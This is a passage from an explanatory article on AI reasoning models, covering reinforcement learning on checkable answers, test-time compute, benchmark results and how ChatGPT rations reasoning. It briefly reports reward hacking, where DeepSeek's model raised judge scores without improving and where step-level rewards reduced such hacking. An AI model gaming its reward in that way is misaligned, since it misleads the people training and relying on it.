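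OpenAI's post doesn't name the algorithm or describe the questions, the source of the rewards or the amount of computation. It also omits whether anything scored the intermediate steps. Outsiders therefore had several theories. OpenAI might have sampled many attempts and trained the model to imitate the successful ones, rewarded good intermediate steps, or used a search procedure to steer the reasoning. Some suggested that it had inserted mistakes into correct solutions so that the model would learn to recover from them.

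DeepSeek's results, which appeared four months after o1-preview, showed that rewarding final answers is enough to produce long, self-correcting reasoning, without any of the more elaborate schemes. OpenAI may have used a different method, but human evaluations hint at a similar one. Judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis but didn't prefer it for some language tasks, which is roughly the pattern one would expect from training on checkable answers.

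### New ability or better reliability

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues published an influential challenge to this kind of training, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after the training, giving them many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

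A made-up case with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose the original model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and after training it solves A 90% of the time and B never. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 6% to 45%. With 128 attempts, the original model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages 50% because it never solves B.

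Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models solved more when given one attempt or a few, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. The researchers concluded that this training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. In contrast, a model trained by distillation to imitate R1's reasoning beat its original at every number of attempts, presumably because it had learned patterns from a stronger model.

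One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved only when both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning outperformed the base model it was trained from at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

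Rewarding correct answers can also improve the reasoning behind them, even though nobody scores it, if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose a fifth of the responses are soundly reasoned, and sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10%. In large groups of responses, the average advantage is then about +1.46 for the sound ones and −0.36 for the others, so training favours sound reasoning.

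But the experiment depends on its judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distilling a version of R1. The judge could favour the kind of reasoning it was trained on, although Wen and colleagues checked its reliability by hand. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the original models were guessing. They read the responses to 25 very hard school mathematics problems that the original model had solved and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing probably explains some of the original models' success on competition problems, but it's unlikely to explain all of it.

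Several experiments from 2026 support the view that models already had most of their reasoning ability before reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which had raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the original model write the responses but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens, which was about 4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the gain from training. Making the original model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. This resembles the 2022 finding that a few words in the prompt could bring out reasoning that a model could already do.

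Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 published models and separated three reasons why a score might rise. A model may finish more often before it runs out of tokens, be right more often when it does finish, or solve problems that its predecessor got wrong in all eight attempts. Most of the change came from finishing more often when the token limit was tight, and from being right more often when it was loose. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets, which is small given how lenient the definition is, since a model that fails eight times may well succeed on the twentieth. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% held up when the models tried again or somebody read the responses. These gains may have been limited because the starting models could already reason at length, leaving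 less to learn.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports mixed evidence that this training improves reasoning. Given 64 attempts, the original model could solve all 29 of the school mathematics problems that training had supposedly taught it to solve. Much of the early improvement was in formatting. But over another 2,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when formatting errors were ignored, which the researchers consider a modest real gain in reasoning.

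The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create ability comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the model has seen. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models on arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning never increased the number of these problems that the models could solve when given 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models had seen, extended their range and raised their score with 128 attempts by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard.

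*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to shorten strings of letters by applying known rules, such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". Before reinforcement learning, the model applied rules one at a time, and the harder puzzles needed more steps than its token limit allowed. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 17.5% of the test puzzles and none in the two hardest groups. During reinforcement learning, it began to combine rules, for instance turning "bae" straight into "a", and learned to solve hard puzzles reliably within 16 attempts. The researchers could check every step, so they know that these shortcuts were valid and that the original training data didn't contain them.

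By comparison, a model trained only to imitate its own successful attempts picked up many invalid shortcuts, because a response can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer. GRPO also uses the failed attempts, so a shortcut that appears mostly in wrong answers becomes less likely.

These results are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the basic steps from which a model can build longer solutions. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If the accuracy of each step rises to 95%, it succeeds 60% of the time. An experimenter who sampled enough attempts would find that the original model could already solve the problem. With 30 steps, the original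 model would need about a billion attempts for each success, while the improved model would succeed 21% of the time. No practical experiment would find the original model's solution, so most people would call the improved model's success a new ability, even though the only change is that each step became more reliable.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes the current consensus that the most important factor is how difficult the training problems are for the model. Reinforcement learning sharpens what a model does on familiar problems and may teach it something new near the limit of its ability. On problems far beyond that limit, every attempt fails, so every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

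It's less clear how far this applies to the largest commercial models. Most experiments with real language models use ones with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and companies don't publish enough about their own training to allow the same comparison. The dispute matters less to ordinary users, who ask once and read one answer. A model that goes from solving a problem one time in ten to nine times in ten is far more useful to them, even if training only made it more likely to give a solution it could already produce.

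### Tasks without a checkable answer

Some tasks are easy to turn into checkable ones. DeepSeek used multiple-choice questions for much of its science training. It also built programming exercises from real bug reports and checked the model's fixes by running the project's tests. The same approach works for finding a particular fact on the web, which helps explain why OpenAI could use reinforcement learning to train its deep research product. But DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on larger software tasks because running the tests took too long, and R1 was not much better at them than the company's ordinary chat model.

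Tasks such as writing a letter or explaining an idea have no single correct answer to check a response against. For these tasks, DeepSeek used the kind of reward model that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, but an AI model judged the responses instead of human contractors. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of responses four times, with their order randomized, and the company kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long ones, which left 66,000 pairs. A separate model, trained on 106,000 labelled examples, scored safety.

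DeepSeek used these judges' preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because with more training the model started to raise its scores without improving. For tasks without a reliable reward, Guo and colleagues relied on examples from human annotators and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. They call extending pure reinforcement learning to such tasks an open challenge.

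Another proposed way around the problem is to reward sound reasoning steps as well as correct answers. In arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, this reduced reward hacking and improved the reasoning. However, a program could check every step in those experiments, which is rarely possible with ordinary prose. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes using demonstrations to teach models to reason, so that no program has to judge the answer.

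Many everyday questions have one part that a program can check and another that requires judgment. If someone asks which of two drugs a regulator approved first, a program can compare the model's answer with the official dates and reward the model if it is correct. If the person also asks why, several explanations may be defensible, and the reward depends on which one the judge finds convincing.

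## What extra reasoning tokens improve and where they fail

A reasoning model can spend more or less computation on the same question, mostly by writing more or fewer reasoning tokens. One of the two charts that OpenAI published with o1 plots the model's accuracy on AIME problems against this test-time compute. Accuracy rose in a fairly straight line, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the computation by the same factor. As a formula:

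accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here a is the accuracy with one unit of computation, and b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. If a is 30 and b is 15, the model scores 30% with one unit, 45% with 10, 60% with 100 and 75% with 1,000. The first gain of 15 points takes nine extra units, the next takes 90, and the one after that takes 900. Doubling the computation always adds about 4.5 points, whether from one unit to two or from 500 to 1,000.

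The first reasoning tokens therefore raise scores more per unit of computation than later ones do. This trend can't continue forever, since no model can score above 100%. OpenAI also didn't publish the amounts of computation, so outsiders couldn't work out how much computation each extra point took.

### o1's results and where models stand now

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, on the 2024 AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The figures are percentages:

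| Model | AIME, one attempt | AIME, vote of 64 | GPQA, one attempt | GPQA, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 50.6 | 56.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 |

These numbers come from the appendix to OpenAI's post. The main text lists GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% and doesn't explain the discrepancy, but o1 scores far higher either way. When OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts per problem and used a trained scoring model to pick the best, o1 reached 93%, which would have put it among the top 500 students in the United States. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest compute setting, so even the single attempts involved a lot of reasoning.

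By late 2026 the best models have moved on from school contests to research mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), mentions AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also mentions Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step. The paper contrasts these results with the mistakes that the same generation of models still makes on questions most people find easy.

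### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to use test-time compute. A model can write a longer chain of thought, make several attempts in parallel, search through a tree of partial solutions, or correct its answer over several turns. OpenAI's table combines the first two.

In a long chain of thought, each step can use or correct earlier steps. Parallel attempts are generated independently, so software has to choose between their answers. Running them at the same time reduces the wait, but 64 attempts still use about 64 times as many tokens as one.

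The simplest way to choose is a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. With three independent attempts, the vote succeeds if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

Taking a majority vote over several attempts reinforces the answer the model already gives most often. If the model is right 60% of the time, voting over three attempts raises accuracy to about 65%, five to 68%, and 25 to 85%. But if it is right only 40% of the time, three attempts lower accuracy to 35%, and 25 lower it to 15%.

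An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so a model's wrong answers tend to scatter, and the most common answer across many attempts can be right even when most attempts are wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six other numbers, each wrong number appears only about 10% of the time, and the right answer will almost always be the most common in 64 attempts.

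This probably helps explain why voting added about nine points to o1's AIME score but less than one on GPQA, where each question has only three wrong options. It can't be the whole explanation, since voting added more than five points to GPT-4o's GPQA score. Perhaps o1's remaining mistakes were more consistent. On the biology questions, voting even lowered o1's score, from 69.2% to 68.4%.

A good checker can beat a vote by picking out a right answer that most attempts missed. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many programs and chose which to submit using tests and a trained scoring model. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions picked at random. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the system scored 362, above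 the gold medal threshold, without this selection step, because the contest's grader checked the programs instead.

### Which tasks repay the tokens

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, tried to measure when reasoning is worth its tokens. They collected 151 runs of models on seven benchmarks, covering 27 model configurations from eight families, and took most of the data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Their measure is the Token Economy Score (TES):

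TES = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)

The score is the gain in accuracy from reasoning, in percentage points, divided by the ratio of tokens used with reasoning to tokens used without it. The tokens include both the reasoning and the final answer. If reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and uses ten times as many tokens, the score is 20 / 10 = 2. If it raises accuracy from 88% to 90% with the same increase in tokens, the score is 0.2. A negative score means that the reasoning model was less accurate.

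Wani and colleagues treat a score of 1 as breaking even, which means a fivefold increase in tokens must raise accuracy by five points. They admit this is only a convention. A hospital pharmacist would presumably pay more for a point of accuracy than someone sorting email.

The average score was highest on AIME 2025. It was also above 1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. It was low on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and slightly positive on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. On CritPt, a set of 71 research-level physics problems, the models without reasoning scored so close to zero that the ratio is a poor measure of usefulness.

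Wani and colleagues conclude that how much extra reasoning helps depends more on a task's structure than on its difficulty. Reasoning helps when each step builds on the one before, as in a proof or a program, but it helps little when the task is mostly recall, since extra tokens can't supply a missing fact.

That explanation is sensible, but a model that already gets most of a test right has little room to improve, which lowers its score whatever the test measures. The score can't fully separate these two explanations. The categories are also a little loose, since the paper first lists IFBench as instruction following and later counts it among the step-by-step tasks. Google's Gemini models had no version without reasoning in the data, so they are compared with the best non-reasoning model from any company, and the result also reflects other differences between the models.

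The evidence on reasoning effort is more convincing, because it compares each model with itself. Wani and colleagues also calculate a marginal score for each increase in effort, which divides the change in accuracy by the growth in tokens. The last column below works backwards from that score:

| Model | Benchmark | Change in effort | Accuracy (points) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | +2.3 | × 2.3 |
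| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra high | +1.5 | × 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | Medium to extra high | −0.5 | × 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | High to extra high | +0.3 | × 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | High to maximum | +2.4 | × 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | High to maximum | −1.7 | × 2.7 |

Returns diminished in every model family that had several effort levels, as the curve for o1 suggested they would. The two drops in accuracy are weaker evidence because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a loss of 1.7 points is three or four questions and could easily be chance.

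### One model with reasoning on and off

With reasoning on, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests, and used about 160 million tokens (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 3 Flash*, 2025). With reasoning off, it scored 55 and used 7.4 million tokens, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

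Reasoning added 16 points for about 22 times as many tokens. The formula from *The Reasoning Tax* gives about 0.74 for these numbers, somewhat below break-even, though index points aren't quite the same as percentage points of accuracy. Many users would still want the extra 16 points.

The measured gain depends on the tests. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, and its pages *Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Reasoning)* and *Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Non-reasoning)* now list estimated scores of 26 and 18, respectively. Smaller changes in reasoning effort also bring smaller gains. The later Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 51 at low effort, 53 at medium and 56 at high (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

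Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same result, so a long chain of thought may just be inefficient. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 at high effort scored the same on the older index, but Claude used 48 million tokens and GPT-5.1 used 81 million.

The increase in everyday use is probably smaller than 22-fold, because the index consists of hard problems. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Flash* announcement, the model may reason for longer on complex requests but uses 30% fewer tokens than Gemini 2.5 Pro on typical traffic.

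### When longer reasoning does harm

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,500 simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. Each question included between one and five irrelevant statements, such as a probability about the fruit, and the answer was always two. With little or no reasoning, the models almost always got it right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. In many of the responses that Gema and colleagues read, the model considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use them.

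The researchers ran the experiment both with a set reasoning budget and without one. Without a set budget, they collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length. This method produced the most dramatic result: DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions with five distractions fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. This doesn't prove that length caused the errors, since whatever led the model to err may also have made its responses longer. R1's accuracy showed no such decline when the researchers set the budget. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined under both methods, so its results are better evidence that extra reasoning can reduce accuracy.

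The effect depends on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on these questions, and it improved with more reasoning when the distractions were Python code and the researchers set the reasoning budget. In a separate grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but irrelevant information, but including a few solved examples in the prompt largely fixed this. Gema and colleagues found no harm from longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic tests. They designed their questions to expose a weakness, not to measure how often it affects ordinary users. It probably does affect them sometimes, because long emails and search results often contain irrelevant numbers.

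### The Illusion of Thinking

A month earlier, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple, had made a much broader criticism of reasoning models. The researchers used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time, and a program checked every move. In the best known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

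The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the solution early, then went on exploring wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero.

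Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed reasoning that carries over to harder problems.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed Apple's experiment. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

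Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. At about ten tokens per move, writing out the solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, roughly five times the 64,000-token limit. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

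The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Apple's revised paper leaves out the impossible puzzles. The objection about length is weaker. Listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that models failed well below their limits. He argues that they stopped early by choice, and one model did write that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and stopping early to save space would not explain an illegal move. Nor would it explain why the models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

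Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so output length was much less of a constraint, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

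A model's success rate can collapse on longer puzzles without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete 31 moves 73% of the time but 255 moves only 8% of the time. At 99.9% per move, it will complete 255 moves 77% of the time and 1,023 moves 36% of the time. This arithmetic can't explain the failures at 11 moves or the shrinking chains of thought, so part of Apple's criticism still stands. In practice, a product that lets the model write and run a program avoids most of these failures, but Apple excluded such tools to test the reasoning itself. All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier.

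### Text and pictures

*Humanity's First Exam* reports much newer results, on questions meant to be easy. Its 544 questions are in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. People answering one question from each group were right 91% of the time. Kelly and colleagues gave each question to 18 models six times, without search or other tools.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the probability that a model gets all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. Here are the results for two models at low and high effort, as percentages:

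| Type of question | Gemini 4 Carbon, low | Gemini 4 Carbon, high | GPT-6.2 Astra, low | GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 55.1 | 97.5 | 57.2 | 98.3 |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Space and position | 67.9 | 73.1 | 72.3 | 90.1 |
| Vision | 66.8 | 69.9 | 83.7 | 90.2 |

In mathematics, extra reasoning took both models from failing nearly half the groups to failing almost none. At either effort level, they could solve practically every group at least once in 16 tries, so the extra reasoning mainly made them more consistent. Because a user needs the answer to be right every time, this supports part of Jensen Huang's claim that reasoning made AI trustworthy. However, the strict measure magnifies the change, as Gemini 4 Carbon's single-try accuracy across all question types rose only from 90.9% to 95.6%.

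Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures. Averaged over the 18 models, higher effort added 29.7 points on logical deduction and 28.5 on satisfying constraints, but only 5.7 on reading text in images, 2.0 on interpreting arrows and 1.9 on counting objects. When Gemini 4 Hydrogen went from about 600 reasoning tokens per question to almost 14,000, its vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. Some of that drop may be chance, because there were only 51 groups of vision questions.

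Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. The gains were probably small because a chain of thought consists of text. If the model detects only seven of the eight keys in a picture, it can reason carefully about those seven and still be wrong.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the 73% isn't a share of everyday errors. But other tests point the same way. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on intuitive visual questions and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something the picture implied but didn't show. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting connected shapes, the best model solved 10.6% at its highest effort setting, while people averaged 96.1%. That test came out in July 2026, before GPT-6, so the newest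 models may do better.

### Everyday requests

None of these benchmarks is a sample of what people ask chatbots, so applying them to everyday use takes some guesswork. Requests with several dependent steps or several exact conditions should gain most from reasoning. Splitting a holiday bill among people who stayed for different numbers of nights, fitting appointments around opening hours, and finding the error in a spreadsheet formula all involve dependent steps. A request with exact conditions might be for a notice that has to stay under 80 words, mention three dates and avoid a certain name.

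Extra reasoning should add little when someone wants a definition, a well-known date or the translation of a short phrase. It also should not help much with counting the people in a photograph.

The evidence on writing is limited, since none of the seven benchmarks in *The Reasoning Tax* tests it. OpenAI's judges didn't prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks, which suggests that extra reasoning helps little with tasks like rewording an email. This matters for Huang's argument about growth, because writing was the largest category among the customer prompts that OpenAI sorted for InstructGPT. If people still use AI in similar ways, reasoning does little for a large share of their requests.

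Many requests fall in between. A standard model can probably summarise a lease well. If the tenant then asks for the earliest date they could leave, the answer may depend on a minimum term, a notice period and a rule that notice starts on the first of the month. A few hundred reasoning tokens are likely to be worth using for that question.

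## How products ration, show and hide reasoning

A few hundred reasoning tokens may be worth using on the lease question, but somebody has to decide to use them. The tenant probably doesn't know that the question is harder than it looks, and the company would rather not pay for a long chain of thought to name the capital of France. Companies have tried several ways of making this decision, and ChatGPT has used most of them.

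### Who decides how much a model reasons

The oldest control is a menu from which users choose a model. OpenAI listed o1-preview as a separate model in ChatGPT, so users had to know it existed and which questions suited it. The list grew with later releases, and Altman eventually called it a "very confusing mess", as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

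Developers got a finer control, the token budget. An example in Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a reasoning budget of 10,000 tokens within a limit of 16,000 for the whole response, which leaves about 6,000 for the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google accepts any budget from 128 to 32,768 tokens but warns that the model may use more or less than the budget. But developers have to pick a number before they know what users will ask. A budget of 2,000 tokens is far more than a definition needs and may be too little for a proof. Anthropic's newer models reject token budgets, and Google now recommends a few broad levels instead.

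OpenAI's current developer guide lists seven reasoning effort settings, from "none" to "max", although some models support only a few of them. It suggests low effort for drafting and customer support, and extra high effort only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. The setting is only guidance, so a model may still write more than the developer expected. The firm limit is on total output tokens. A model that reaches it while still reasoning stops without giving an answer, and the developer still pays. OpenAI recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens at first.

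Increasingly, the model itself determines whether to reason. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude does this separately for each request, so one conversation can contain answers with and without reasoning. Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks when its effort setting is low, almost always reasons when the setting is high (the default), and always reasons at the two settings above that. Adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message makes reasoning more likely, but the effect can depend on the exact wording. OpenAI's and Google's models also adjust their reasoning to the request. Developers can ask several of the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to reason less, but can no longer switch reasoning off.

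A router is separate software that reads each request and sends it to a fast model or a slow one. An ideal router would choose the slow model whenever:

(p_slow − p_fast) × V > W + C

p_slow and p_fast are the slow and fast models' chances of giving a good answer, V is what a good answer is worth to the user, and W and C are the costs of the extra wait and the extra computation. If a good answer is worth 50 cents and the extra wait and computation together cost 10 cents, reasoning is worth using when it raises the chance of a good answer from 60% to 90%, a gain of 15 cents, but not when it raises the chance from 97% to 98%, a gain of half a cent.

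A real router has none of these numbers and must estimate them from the request before either model has done any work. This is hard because some difficult questions look easy. The question about the two drugs, for instance, looks like simple recall until someone starts comparing dates. A model that controls its own reasoning can at least detect the difficulty partway through and keep reasoning.

### The GPT-5 router

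OpenAI gave ChatGPT a router when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of fast models and reasoning models in different sizes, though many users thought it was a single model. The router chose which model to use.

The launch went badly. Altman said the automatic switcher had at times made GPT-5 perform significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). Some users missed older models they had treated as friends or therapists. Others disliked losing control over which model answered, and a few suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them. In Goldman's article, Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of an AI sales company, said of routing, "When it whiffs, it feels broken." OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. It also brought back a menu with the options Auto, Fast and Thinking, according to AI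 News' *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*.

The router got more people to use reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, Altman said that the share of free users using them had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*).

Before the router, fewer than one in a hundred free users were using a reasoning model, although they had been able to press a "Think" button since April 2025. Among Plus subscribers, who paid for access, about one in 14 were. This casts doubt on Jensen Huang's claim that o1 made ChatGPT take off. Reasoning models may have improved ChatGPT's reputation, but hardly any free users could have been coming back for the reasoning itself before August 2025.

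The later figures count users rather than requests, so someone who used a reasoning model once may count as much as someone who used one all day. They also come from the days after a heavily publicised launch, when people were probably asking harder questions than usual.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for users on the free plan and Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) said the company was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning" in order "to maximize choice". These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they picked Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

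WIRED, as summarised by The Decoder, reported a different reason. A source familiar with the matter said the router had hurt the number of daily active users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI said feedback showed that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. It also said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved. The title of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gives cost as a third explanation.

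The change also removed a safety measure. When conversations showed signs of mental distress, the router had been sending them to reasoning models, which OpenAI had considered better at handling them. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on its safety tests.

### What the episode says about waiting

A router could annoy people even if it improved their answers. Suppose a fast model replies in 3 seconds and a reasoning model in 60, and the router sends one request in ten to the reasoning model. The average wait nearly triples, from 3 seconds to 8.7. Users haven't asked for the delay and may not know why it is happening, so somebody who wants a quick recipe substitution might well close the app.

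OpenAI has made other changes that suggest it worries about delay. It added an "Answer now" button that cuts the reasoning short. In October 2026 it introduced a version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT that can start answering while it is still reasoning or using tools, then add to the answer. OpenAI also advises developers who need a quick response to have the model write a short preamble before its deeper reasoning.

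The router's withdrawal is decent evidence that waiting matters to free users, but weak evidence of how much. The claim about daily use comes from one unnamed source, with no figures, and OpenAI had its own good reasons to want cheaper answers. People also had other complaints about GPT-5, including its tone and the faulty routing at launch, any of which could have reduced use.

Daily use is also a poor measure of answer quality. If a reasoning model settles a question in one reply instead of three, the user may have less reason to come back that day. Even if the source was right, the finding would be only that people disliked waiting for reasoning they hadn't requested, and those who choose to wait may still like the result. Free users also may not have lost all reasoning in December, because a month earlier OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 Instant a light form of adaptive reasoning for tougher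 questions.

Still, if reasoning had attracted most people to ChatGPT, it would be odd for OpenAI to make it harder for free users to reach.

### ChatGPT's controls since the router

Free and Go users could still choose reasoning from a menu. In March 2026, their Thinking option used a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026).

In June, OpenAI replaced the model names in the menu with reasoning levels for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) lists Instant, Medium and High, with higher settings for Pro. Subscribers could also choose whether Instant switched to Medium automatically when a question needed more reasoning, which kept the router's basic idea as a setting they could turn off.

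The bigger change came on 6 August 2026. Until then, Instant and Thinking were separate models, and switching between them could change a conversation's tone as well as its depth. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model would now provide both quick answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro users, who would control it with a slider. Free and Go users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats and a new Think button for harder questions. The button reached the web version by 14 August. In October OpenAI moved Free and Go users to GPT-6 Luna, and paying users to the larger GPT-6 Sol.

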